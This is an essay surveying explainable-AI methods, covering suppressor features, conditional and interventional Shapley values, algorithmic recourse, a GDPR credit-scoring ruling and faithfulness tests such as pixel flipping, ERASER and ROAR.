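A successful user study can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights words as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

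A user who noticed the pattern could answer every yes-or-no question correctly by accepting the model's answer when words are highlighted and reversing it when punctuation is highlighted. The explanations would then be as useful as possible, even though every one of them is false. They would show the user whether the model's answer is correct, but not what they are supposed to show.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that users' performance doesn't test whether an explanation is true of the model. They consider a convincing but false explanation especially dangerous when a judge uses a model's prediction of reoffending and believes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. An explanation's usefulness therefore can't by itself define what it means for a model to use a feature. Merry and colleagues avoid this problem by also requiring accuracy, but then they need a separate account of what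 makes a claim about the model accurate.

### Recourse: the cheapest change that works

Researchers have formalised the problem of algorithmic recourse from its purpose, which is to tell someone with an unfavourable decision, such as a rejected loan application, what to do to get a better one. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that a counterfactual explanation shows people what would have to be different about them but not what actions would achieve it, because changing one fact about a person can change others.

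They look for the cheapest set of actions A that changes the decision:

minimise cost(A) subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x)

Here h is the model's decision, x contains the person's current feature values, and x_A contains the values after the actions have had all their effects. x_A is computed from a structural causal model. Other constraints exclude impossible actions, such as getting younger.

In their example, an applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The bank approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000, and this applicant is $25,000 short. If the two features were independent, the applicant would need either $25,000 more salary or $5,000 more savings. But suppose that people save 30% of their salary, so that savings = 0.3 × salary + U, where U is whatever else affects this person's savings. The effect of a $10,000 raise then takes three steps to calculate:

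1. Find U from the present values: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to 85,000.
3. Recalculate the savings: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The new total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is just enough. As a fraction of the feature's range, the raise is about half as large a change as saving another $5,000 directly.

The paper also compared the two kinds of advice for 50 people in a German credit dataset whom a model had classed as credit risks. Following the nearest counterfactual took 39% more effort on average than following the causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The causal advice was certain to take less effort, because the causal method searches for the action that requires the least effort under the same assumptions. The size of the difference depends on an invented measure of effort and on causal equations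 estimated from the data by linear regression.

The main difficulty is knowing the equations. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that, without the true equations, no amount or type of data can in general guarantee recourse. The exception is an action that changes only features that affect no other features.

Their proof uses two causal models that differ in one place. A random number U is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K. In certain cases, the first model sets a feature to U and the second sets it to K − U. Both rules make every value equally likely, so the models predict the same distribution of data, even in experiments. But for one person, we can infer from the observed values that U was 0. If this person had acted differently, the feature would have been 0 under the first model and K under the second.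 A bank that approves only people with the value K would therefore have approved this person under the second model but not the first.

The paper offers two weaker alternatives. One assumes a particular form of random noise and averages over many possible equations. The other estimates the average effect of an action on similar people. Both aim for a high probability of success instead of a guarantee, and both still require a diagram of which features cause which. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that hidden common causes would add uncertainty.

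Recourse as defined here changes the model's decision but may not change the target it predicts, just as treating a symptom may not cure the disease. This is a flaw if the purpose is to treat a patient, but not if it is to get a loan from a bank that relies on the model. Stating the problem exactly at least makes clear which purpose the solution serves and what knowledge it requires.

### A refused phone contract

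European law gives people a right to explanations without using any of these formal definitions. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because CK had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was in fact good. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the meaning of this phrase in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

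The credit-scoring company must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied so that people can understand which of their personal data it used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). It need not disclose the algorithm itself, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains, and an authority or court weighs any trade secrets against the person's rights. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

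This wording comes closest to use as influence. To challenge a decision, CK needs to know which entries affected it, since an error in any of them could have caused the refusal. The Court also suggests telling people the extent to which a change in their personal data would have led to a different result, which measures influence for one person. The wording does not require the data to be associated with failing to pay. A company with a model like x1 − x2 would have to mention both features, and the customer could easily conclude that the second one predicts bad debts.

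The ruling also resembles Merry and colleagues' definition, because it specifies an audience and a purpose and requires language the audience can understand. An explanation that meets the ruling's requirements could help CK find a wrong entry, but it might not help CK get the contract. Getting the contract is a question of recourse, which depends on what else changes when a person changes one thing.

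## Does the model alone settle what it uses, or the data too?

A company that tells a customer about a suppressor in its formula describes the formula correctly, but may give the customer a false idea of which people pay their bills. Researchers who define use as influence say that the model x1 − x2 plainly uses the baseline, and that an explanation that omits it misdescribes the model. Supporters of the SAP reply that calling the baseline important misleads nearly everyone who hears it, because the baseline is unrelated to the disease.

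The two sides agree about how the example works but disagree about which set of features people should call important. In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues put both features in the set that influences the model, and only the first in the set related to the target. Gjølbye and colleagues object that weights of 1 and −1 suggest equal contributions, although the subtraction removes the second feature from the result.

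### A hiring model that corrects for sex

Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute. The attribute may carry information about how well people will work. It may also carry an irrelevant signal, which the model extracts to remove it from its output.

Suppose men score four points higher on an aptitude test than women who would do the job equally well. A model trained to predict job performance learns to subtract four points from men's scores. Equally capable men and women then get the same prediction on average.

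A defender of the influence view can point to a man and a woman who both score 70. The model gives him 66 and her 70, and changing the entry for sex would change his result, so an explanation that left out sex would misinform him about his own case. A rule against treating applicants differently by sex might forbid this model regardless of the correction's purpose, and a court could not consider whether it does if the explanation omitted sex.

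The SAP side can reply that people who hear "sex was important" will probably think the model expects one sex to do better work. They may demand that the company delete the attribute, which would leave the test's four-point bias in the predictions. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) suggest that it may generally be desirable for models that predict reoffending to include race or sex solely to remove its effect.

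Both replies seem right to me, because each helps avoid a different mistake. Saying "The model reads the applicant's sex to cancel a bias in the test" would avoid both mistakes. But the formula alone does not show that the test is biased.

### The same formula with other data

Suppose a second hospital applies x1 − x2 to two blood markers. On average, x1 is one unit higher in patients with the disease and one unit lower in patients without it, and x2 does the opposite. Within each group, the markers vary independently with a variance of 1. x2 alone gives the right diagnosis 84% of the time, and combining it with x1 raises accuracy to 92%.

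The model computes the same function in both hospitals, with gradient (1, −1), but x2 removes noise in the first hospital and is evidence of disease in the second. Haufe and colleagues make this point about weights in general, and conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model without knowing how its training data arose.

The example supports only the narrower conclusion that we need the data to say what role x2 plays in predicting the disease. We can tell from the model alone whether it reads x2 and how its output responds to x2. A defender of the influence view can accept both points and still say that the model uses x2 in both hospitals.

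### Two ways to change a baseline

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing a change in the record with a change in the patient. If someone types a new baseline b into the computer, the output changes to

f = (y + d) − b

If a drug changes the patient's real baseline to b, the marker changes with it and the output stays the same:

f = (y + b) − b = y

Neither intervention affects the disease.

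Haufe and colleagues write that, in an equivalent example, intervening on the suppressor would not affect the model's output. This is true if the intervention changes the patient, but not if it changes only the patient's record. Janzing and colleagues, who distinguish a person's true features from the model's inputs, mean changes to the inputs. A developer looking for data-entry errors needs to know what happens when the record changes, while a doctor prescribing the drug needs to know what happens when the patient changes.

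The drug leaves the output unchanged only because the model removes the baseline completely. Suppose the laboratory measures the baseline with a random error of variance ¼. The best linear model then subtracts only 0.8 times the reading from the marker, apart from an overall scaling factor. Raising the patient's real baseline by 1 raises the marker by 1 and the subtracted amount by 0.8, so the output rises by 0.2. Few real measurements are perfect, so changing a suppressor in the world will often affect the output too.

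### The conditional Shapley value

The *conditional Shapley value* brings the data into the score. When a feature is absent, it uses what the known features reveal about it:

v(S) = E[ f(X) given X_S = x_S ]

For the patient with x = (0, −1), neither feature alone changes the odds of disease, so v(∅), v({1}) and v({2}) are all 0, while v({1, 2}) = 1. Each feature adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each scores the average, ½. The interventional form gave the marker 0 and the baseline 1.

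For other patients, let m = (e^(2·x1) − 1)/(e^(2·x1) + 1) be the expected output given the marker alone. The marker scores ½(y + m) and the baseline scores ½(y − m). For a patient with the disease and an average baseline, x = (1, 0), the marker scores 0.88 and the baseline 0.12. Over all patients, the scores average 0.78 and 0.22 in absolute value. The baseline's score is positive for patients with the disease, whether their baseline is high or low, because it reflects how much the baseline helps to interpret the marker.

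### Unread features and impossible patients

Each form has a serious weakness, which a few variations on the model make visible. All the scores below are for the patient at (0, −1), with the marker's score first:

| Model | Output | Interventional scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | 1 | 0 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Sign of (x1 − x2) | 1 | 0.26 and 0.74 | ½ and ½ |
| (x1 − x2)³ | 1 | −3 and 4 | ½ and ½ |
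| x1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and −½ |

The last model computes its output without the baseline, but the conditional form gives the baseline a score of −½. A low baseline suggests a low marker, so learning the baseline lowers the expected output. This score violates the Dummy axiom, which requires a feature with no influence to score zero.

The first three models give the same output for every patient who could exist, because x1 − x2 is always 1 or −1, but their interventional scores differ greatly. When the marker is fixed at 0, the only possible baselines are −1 and 1, and a baseline drawn at random from the population has no chance of being exactly either. The interventional form therefore averages each model's outputs for patients who could not exist, and the three formulas disagree on those patients.

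In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the choice between the two forms a catch-22. They object that a model has learned little about inputs unlike its training data, so its behaviour on them need not help explain an ordinary prediction. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP generates, so the resulting explanations make the models look fair.

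A defender of the interventional form can answer that the three models do differ. If a clerk mistakenly enters a baseline of 2 for this patient, the models output −2, −1 and −8. This is a good answer for someone worried about data-entry errors, but it does not help someone who wants to understand a correctly recorded case.

Kumar and colleagues also show that conditional scores depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose the records contain the baseline twice and the model reads only one copy. If we apply their argument to the patient at (0, −1), the marker's score rises from ½ to ⅔ and each copy of the baseline gets ⅙. Together the two copies score ⅓, less than the single baseline did, although neither the model nor the patient has changed.

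### True to the model or true to the data

The 2020 paper "True to the Model or True to the Data?" by Chen and colleagues argues that the right form depends on the application, and supports this with three datasets.

For the first, they used health survey records from 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They calculated scores for these four features and for body mass index, which the model did not receive. The interventional form gave body mass index a score of zero. The conditional form gave it a nonzero score and reduced the relative importance of the other features, because body mass index is correlated with them.

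Chen and colleagues think the conditional form can reveal when a model still depends, through correlated features, on a sensitive attribute that developers have removed. They acknowledge that a simpler correlation analysis can do this too. But a positive score doesn't distinguish a feature that stands in for the attribute from one that merely correlates with it.

On the second dataset, the LendingClub loans, the interventional form was better at finding changes that lowered the predicted risk of default. As noted earlier, the measure of success nearly guaranteed this result.

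The third concerned scientific discovery. They used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 genes at random and invented a drug response equal to the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. Then they trained a lasso, a linear model that gives most features a weight of zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes at every cutoff.

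A lasso tends to keep only some genes from a correlated group, and may drop one that matters. Conditional scores give the dropped gene a share of the credit. An elastic net instead spreads its weights over correlated genes, and its interventional scores recovered the true genes about as well as the lasso's conditional scores. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop.

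These experiments show that the two forms suit different tasks, but "true to the data" is a misleading name for the conditional form. That form gives half the credit to a baseline that is independent of the disease, so it does not meet the SAP's standard, as Wilming and colleagues also derived. The leukaemia experiment could not reveal this problem because its invented response was a sum of gene activities, which left no noise in those genes for a suppressor to remove.

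Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, object to the labels for another reason. They think conditional values are true to both the model and the data. They imagine a risk model that returns its first feature and ignores a second, correlated one. In a court, the first feature is whether someone has reoffended before and the second is race. In a hospital, the first is a high heart rate and the second is obesity. The defendant needs to know that the model ignores race, but the patient may benefit from hearing about obesity, since losing weight could lower the heart rate.

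The hospital example assumes that obesity causes a high heart rate, which a correlation between the two does not establish. Michiels and colleagues prefer causal information in principle, but they use the conditional form because causal knowledge is often unavailable.

To avoid choosing between the forms, they split each conditional score into a direct part and a part that comes from dependence between features. For the patient at (0, −1), the baseline's score of ½ has a direct part of 1, because entering a low baseline raises the output by 1. The other part is −½, because a low baseline also suggests a low marker, which cancels that rise in the half of the orders where the marker is still unknown. The marker's ½ is all direct. The split is more informative than a single score, but it still doesn't show whether the baseline is related to the disease.

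Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, also concludes that neither form is better in general, because each is right for a different question. Practice remains divided. Recent versions of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, use the interventional form by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard.

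The choice between conditional and interventional Shapley values may matter less to people's decisions than to the theory. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. None reliably improved accuracy over showing no explanation. The conditional form raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by 58%, while the corresponding interventional form had no clear effect on confidence. The conditional scores were also rougher approximations, matching the top feature from a more exact calculation 63% of the time, compared with 80% for the interventional scores.

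### Watermarks that a model did or did not learn

If a feature's importance depends on what a model learned from its data, changing the data should change the scores. Clark and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They made three versions of the collection:

- A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative.
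- It appeared on half of each class, so it was only a nuisance.
- It did not appear at all.

They trained 25 neural networks on each version and tested every network on all three. The table shows the AUROC, which is the chance that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat:

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with nuisance watermark | Tested without watermark |
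|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Nuisance | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first group of networks had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog, since their accuracy fell sharply once the watermark no longer indicated one. The second group had learned to classify images despite the watermark.

Clark and colleagues then gave every network two copies of each test photograph, one with the watermark and one without. They applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP and two versions of LRP. For each result, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image.

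This ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, whichever photographs the network had learned from. Across all the networks, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative or a nuisance during training explained only 2% to 3%, partly because its presence caused so much of the variation. But its role in training explained only about 5% to 10% even of the variation that its presence left unexplained.

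This result counts against both views. Under the SAP, a method must not mark the nuisance watermark as important, but that watermark got almost as much importance as the informative one. On the influence view, the first group's scores should have been clearly higher than the second group's, because the watermark apparently shifted the first group's outputs much more. Clark and colleagues did not measure that shift directly, however, and networks trained with the nuisance watermark may still have needed the pixels under it to undo its effect.

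They conclude that the scores mostly reflect how conspicuous a part of the picture is. A simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network, produced similar results. When they reversed the colour encoding, so that larger numbers meant darker pixels, SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more, even though the networks were about as accurate as before. This change is understandable for SHAP, because it scored pixels against a reference value of zero, which means black in the usual encoding and white in the reversed one.

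A second experiment made whole photographs of animals and vehicles lighter or darker. For every method except deconvolution, the importance given to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was.

The scores depended somewhat on training. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance when it had been informative than when it had been a nuisance. The scores were highest for networks that had never seen a watermark, and the difference between these networks and those trained with the watermark as a nuisance explained 10% to 33% of the variation. This conflicts with the claim that the scores are largely independent of the model. It also means that a high score can be a sign that the network has not learned about a feature.

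The experiment used one kind of network and the methods' default settings, and it ignored the sign of each score. Signed scores might have shown that the first group counted the watermark towards "dog". Still, a bright watermark in one of these maps did not show that the network had learned to rely on it.

### What is verbal and what is factual

Once people agree on how the output responds to the input and how the baseline relates to the disease, whether x1 − x2 "uses" the baseline depends only on what "uses" means. No further test of the model could settle that, but having one word for reading a feature and another for treating it as evidence about the target would.

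What people infer from the existing words is a question of fact. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. One group considered factors such as education, expensive clothes and an office plant, with no mention of AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted a low salary. A third group also received explanations, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if the friend had owned an office plant.

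Learning that the system used the factors changed people's ratings of how well the factors predict salary. The explanations did not change those ratings further, but they made people more willing to recommend acting on the factors. So people draw conclusions about the world from statements about a model, as the SAP side claims. In a second experiment, a warning that AI systems capture correlations, but not necessarily causes, weakened the effect. Even this warning would mislead people about a suppressor, because it implies that the suppressor correlates with the target.

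Other studies had similar results. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), participants tended to treat the features with the highest scores as the ones to act on. *Expl(AI)ned* found that explanations changed people's beliefs about which information was relevant to a task, but unevenly. It attributes this unevenness to confirmation bias.

Tešić and Hahn did not include a suppressor, so their results don't show how often people would misunderstand one. An experiment could test this by giving doctors the marker, the baseline and a diagnosis from x1 − x2. One group would read that the baseline was important, another that the model used it only to correct the marker, and a third would see an explanation that left it out. A control group would see only the diagnosis. All of them would then answer three questions with known answers:

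- Is the disease more common among people with low baselines? (No.)
- Could a wrongly typed baseline change the diagnosis? (Yes.)
- Would a drug that changes the real baseline change the diagnosis? (No.)

If the SAP side is right about readers, the first group should get the first question wrong much more often than the control group. If leaving out the baseline does the harm the influence side fears, the third group should do worst on the second question. The results could also show whether the longer description prevents both mistakes.

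## Do faithfulness and fidelity tests measure use?

An experiment on readers could show which wording misleads people, but not whether an explanation describes the model correctly. Researchers usually check that with tests of *faithfulness*. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that more than half of recent explainability papers claim to run such tests. If a faithfulness test measured use, it could settle the dispute about the baseline.

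Jacovi and Goldberg describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process". They contrast it with *plausibility*, or how convincing the explanation is to people. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, whether or not they match what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests, because anyone who could recognise the model's reasoning wouldn't need the explanation.

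This definition raises the original problem again. People who agree that the model's reasoning process is the subtraction x1 − x2 still disagree about whether the baseline is one of the reasons for the diagnosis. Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two such processes. They found no standard answer in the literature, only tests that rest on unstated assumptions.

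### Three assumptions behind the tests

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. Whether a method fails this test depends on which inputs count. The models x1 − x2 and (x1 − x2)³ agree on every patient who could exist, but their interventional Shapley values differ. Interventional Shapley values therefore fail the test if only possible patients count. If typing errors count too, the models make different predictions, so this example doesn't show that the method is unfaithful. The assumption is also doubtful for anyone who cares about intermediate steps, since x1 and (x1 − x2) + x2 always give the same output but compute it through different steps.

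Robustness tests can count an accurate explanation as unfaithful. They reject methods whose explanations change sharply between nearly identical inputs, based on the *prediction assumption* that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. But some models switch from one feature to another between such inputs. For example, the function min(x1, x2) outputs 1 at both (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1), but a different feature is the smaller one at each point. The gradient accurately reflects this switch by jumping from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so a robustness test would reject it.

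Tests that erase highlighted words or pixels rely on the *linearity assumption*, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that they contribute independently. This assumption fails for exclusive-or, where the effect of changing one bit depends entirely on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg report the assumption without endorsing it.

All three are better at refuting a method than at confirming one, since a single counterexample is enough to refute it. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail eventually, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They therefore call for measuring degrees of faithfulness, either for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input space. They don't provide formulas for this, so anyone who writes one has to decide what it should measure.

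### Fidelity and the wrong route to the right output

When an explanation is itself a model, researchers can measure its *fidelity*, which is how closely it reproduces the original model's outputs. For a stand-in model g, a common measure is

R² = 1 − E[(f − g)²] / Var(f)

A perfect score of 1 does not show that the two models reach their outputs in the same way. Suppose the patient records also contain a definitive laboratory test, t, which always equals y. The stand-in g = t then matches x1 − x2 for every patient. Yet g reads neither the marker nor the baseline, and the hospital's model never reads t. Editing only t in the records would reveal the difference, because g's output would change and the hospital model's would not. No edit could distinguish a model that computes x1 from one that computes (x1 − x2) + x2, because their outputs are equal for every input.

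Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use fidelity to test explanations that are not themselves models. They read each feature's effect off the explanation, add the effects, and measure how well the sum reproduces the model's output on unseen data. They fit only a constant, so a flexible stand-in model can't make up for a poor explanation. Across 13 real and 9 artificial datasets, partial dependence plots scored best when features were independent, and SHAP scored best on real data with dependent features.

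In the two-feature example, the partial dependence curves are x1 and −x2. They add up to the model itself, so R² is 1. M-plots show a flat line for the baseline, as the statistical association property (SAP) requires, and their curves reach an R² of only about 0.55. They score lower because they leave out the suppressor, which the model subtracts, and the curves can't reproduce the model's output without it.

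### Deleting what the explanation highlights

Most faithfulness tests remove features and watch the output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced a widely used version for images, a form of *pixel flipping*:

1. Divide the image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels and rank them by their importance in the explanation.
2. Replace the top region with random pixel values and run the classifier again.
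3. Do the same with the next region, and continue for 100 regions, or about 16% of the image.
4. Average the drop in the class score over all steps and images.

With x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after k replacements and L for the number of steps, the result for one image is

AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] · Σ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

where the sum runs from k = 0 to L. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a higher value is better. On three collections of 5,040 photographs each, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did best. On one of them, gradient maps did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues point out that the gradient addresses a slightly different problem, namely which small changes would alter the score. A low AOPC can therefore mean that an explanation answers another question, not that it is wrong about the model.

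For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures. Let r be the words that an explanation selects and p the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

comprehensiveness = p(all words) − p(all words except r)

sufficiency = p(all words) − p(only r)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model's confidence drops a lot when the selected words are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning its confidence drops little when only those words are kept.

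Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour opposite explanations. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has either a high salary and a steady job, or savings and a guarantor, and an applicant has all four. The explanation "salary and job" has perfect sufficiency, since these two alone secure approval, but zero comprehensiveness, since the applicant would still be approved without them. The explanation "salary and savings" has perfect comprehensiveness, since removing both leaves neither route to approval, but the two alone would not secure approval. Both explanations are correct. In the logic-based approach, "salary and job" is a sufficient reason and "salary and savings" is a contrastive explanation.

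A deletion test only approximately checks for a sufficient reason, which guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. The test uses just one replacement for those values, or a few random ones.

### Retraining after removal

A classifier may also fail on an altered image just because it has never seen anything like it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed the size of this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant. The accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.5%.

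Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore works like this:

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five times for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

A steep drop counts in favour of the explanation method. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass) did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which average over noisy copies of the image, did much better. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later found a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores, so some of these differences may reflect how blurry a map is.

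ROAR retrains the model, so it measures what a new network can learn without the highlighted pixels rather than what the original network uses. This is close to the risk-based notion of relevance in *Null importance*. Suppose a hospital's model uses only the marker, although the hospital's records also contain the baseline. A newly trained model would use both and reach 100%, and removing the baseline would lower this to 84%, so the baseline would look important to the hospital's model even though that model never reads it. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem and advise masking, before retraining, any inputs that the model is known to ignore.

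The artificial data on which Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR show the difference. Four of the 16 features contain a weak signal, and all 16 contain the same noise in varying amounts. The other 12 contain only noise, so they are suppressors, although the paper calls them uninformative. Hooker and colleagues ranked these 12 first, as the worst possible explanation, and removed features in that order. Accuracy fell quickly when they did not retrain the model. They think this wrongly made a bad ranking look good, because with retraining, accuracy did not fall much until the 12 were gone.

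But a least-squares model trained on all 16 features puts weight on the suppressors to cancel the shared noise. Replacing them disrupts this cancellation, so the quick fall is correct on the influence view. After retraining, the model no longer needs the suppressors because the four informative features can cancel most of the noise among themselves. In the two-feature example, only the baseline can cancel the noise, so it would count as important under ROAR too.

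### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, kept the image fixed and changed the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the explanation at each stage with the original. An explanation that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned. In a second test, they compared explanations from a network trained on correct labels with those from one trained on shuffled labels.

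Gradients passed these tests, and guided backpropagation failed. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how its maps were compared. The maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the sizes of the scores stayed correlated with the originals. When the comparison included the signs of the scores, the correlation dropped to zero almost immediately.

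*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed too when the images were constructed to contain several objects and the correct label depended on only one of them.

Parameter randomisation assumes little about use, only that an explanation of a model must depend on the model. If we replace the weights of x1 − x2 with random ones, the gradient and the Pattern scores both change, so both methods pass even though they disagree about the baseline. A list of each feature's correlation with the disease would fail because it doesn't depend on the model.

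| Test | Sense of "use" it presupposes | Result for the baseline in x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, comprehensiveness | Influence on the output | Replacing it lowers accuracy from 100% to 84% |
| Sufficiency | Being enough for the decision, for the chosen replacement | 50% accuracy alone, 100% with the marker |
| ROAR | Usefulness to a newly trained model | Removing it lowers accuracy from 100% to 84% |
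| Fidelity | None, only matching outputs | A sum of the features' effects needs it for a perfect score |
| Parameter randomisation | Any dependence on the model | Methods pass whether or not they highlight it |

### The suppressor passes

If we replace every patient's baseline, x2, with its mean of 0, the model x1 − x2 becomes x1 and its accuracy drops to 84%. Replacing an irrelevant column, such as the patient's record number, would not change the accuracy. An explanation that ranks the baseline above the record number therefore scores better on this test than one that ranks them in reverse, although neither is associated with the disease.

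The marker still ranks first across the whole population, because accuracy drops to 50% without it. For a single patient, the baseline can rank first instead. The patient at (0, −1) has an output of 1. This patient's marker is already at its mean, so setting it to the mean changes nothing, while setting the baseline to its mean lowers the output to 0. If we use the output in place of a probability, the baseline alone gets perfect scores for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

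Wilming and colleagues derived the general result for their model with noisier features, in which s1 is the standard deviation of the noise in the marker and c is its correlation with the baseline. They imitated pixel flipping by setting the weight of the baseline to zero. If the marker has a weight of 1, the mean squared error rises by

c²·s1²

This is the part of the marker's noise variance that the baseline can predict and therefore remove. It is 0.64 when c = 0.8 and s1 = 1. An explanation that highlights a suppressor will appear more faithful the more noise the suppressor removes. Permutation importance is twice the removed variance because permuting also brings in another patient's noise.

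Wilming and colleagues add that many faithfulness metrics are defined only by an algorithm and so count as explanation methods themselves. For example, a method that ranks features by how far the output falls when each is replaced would tend to score well on pixel flipping because it resembles the test. Haufe and colleagues conclude that both metrics and methods neglect how features depend on one another in the data.

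Someone who defines use as influence can reply that the test results are correct, because the baseline influences the model's diagnoses and they get worse without it. DeYoung and colleagues call an explanation faithful if the selected words influenced the prediction, and Samek and colleagues write that a heat map "always represents the classifier's view". Neither group claims that an explanation also gives information about the disease.

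This defence works, but it means that a deletion test can't be evidence for the influence view, because taking a drop in the output as a sign of importance already assumes that view. The test can show that one explanation describes influence better than another, but supporters of the SAP never disputed that the baseline has influence.

### How far the tests disagree

Even among tests that ignore the target, the choice matters. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, *infidelity*, can each rank two explanations in the opposite order to either of the others. Infidelity changes the input by a random amount I and compares the change in output with the change that the scores φ predict:

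E[ (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ]

Lower scores are better. The running example is enough to produce a reversal. The table shows the measures for three explanations of the patient at (0, −1). Infidelity is calculated with standard normal changes. For the other two measures, the selected feature is the one with the highest score in the explanation.

| Explanation (marker, baseline) | Infidelity, lower is better | Comprehensiveness, higher is better | Sufficiency, lower is better |
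|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pattern (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Interventional Shapley value (0, 1) | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley value ranks last on infidelity and first on the other two measures. Infidelity treats each score as a rate of change, like a gradient, whereas a Shapley value is the amount a feature has contributed. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreements to this kind of mismatch. A list of scores doesn't specify what the scores mean about the model, so each test relies on its own interpretation.

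They reconstruct eight tests in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to try, which response counts in favour of the explanation, and how to combine the results. In their view, the tests share a single requirement of faithfulness, which is incomplete until the purpose of the explanation is specified. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. Official guidance requires the reasons in the notice to describe factors "actually considered or scored", which favours tests of influence. The guidance prescribes no single method for selecting the reasons, so some choices about the test remain open.

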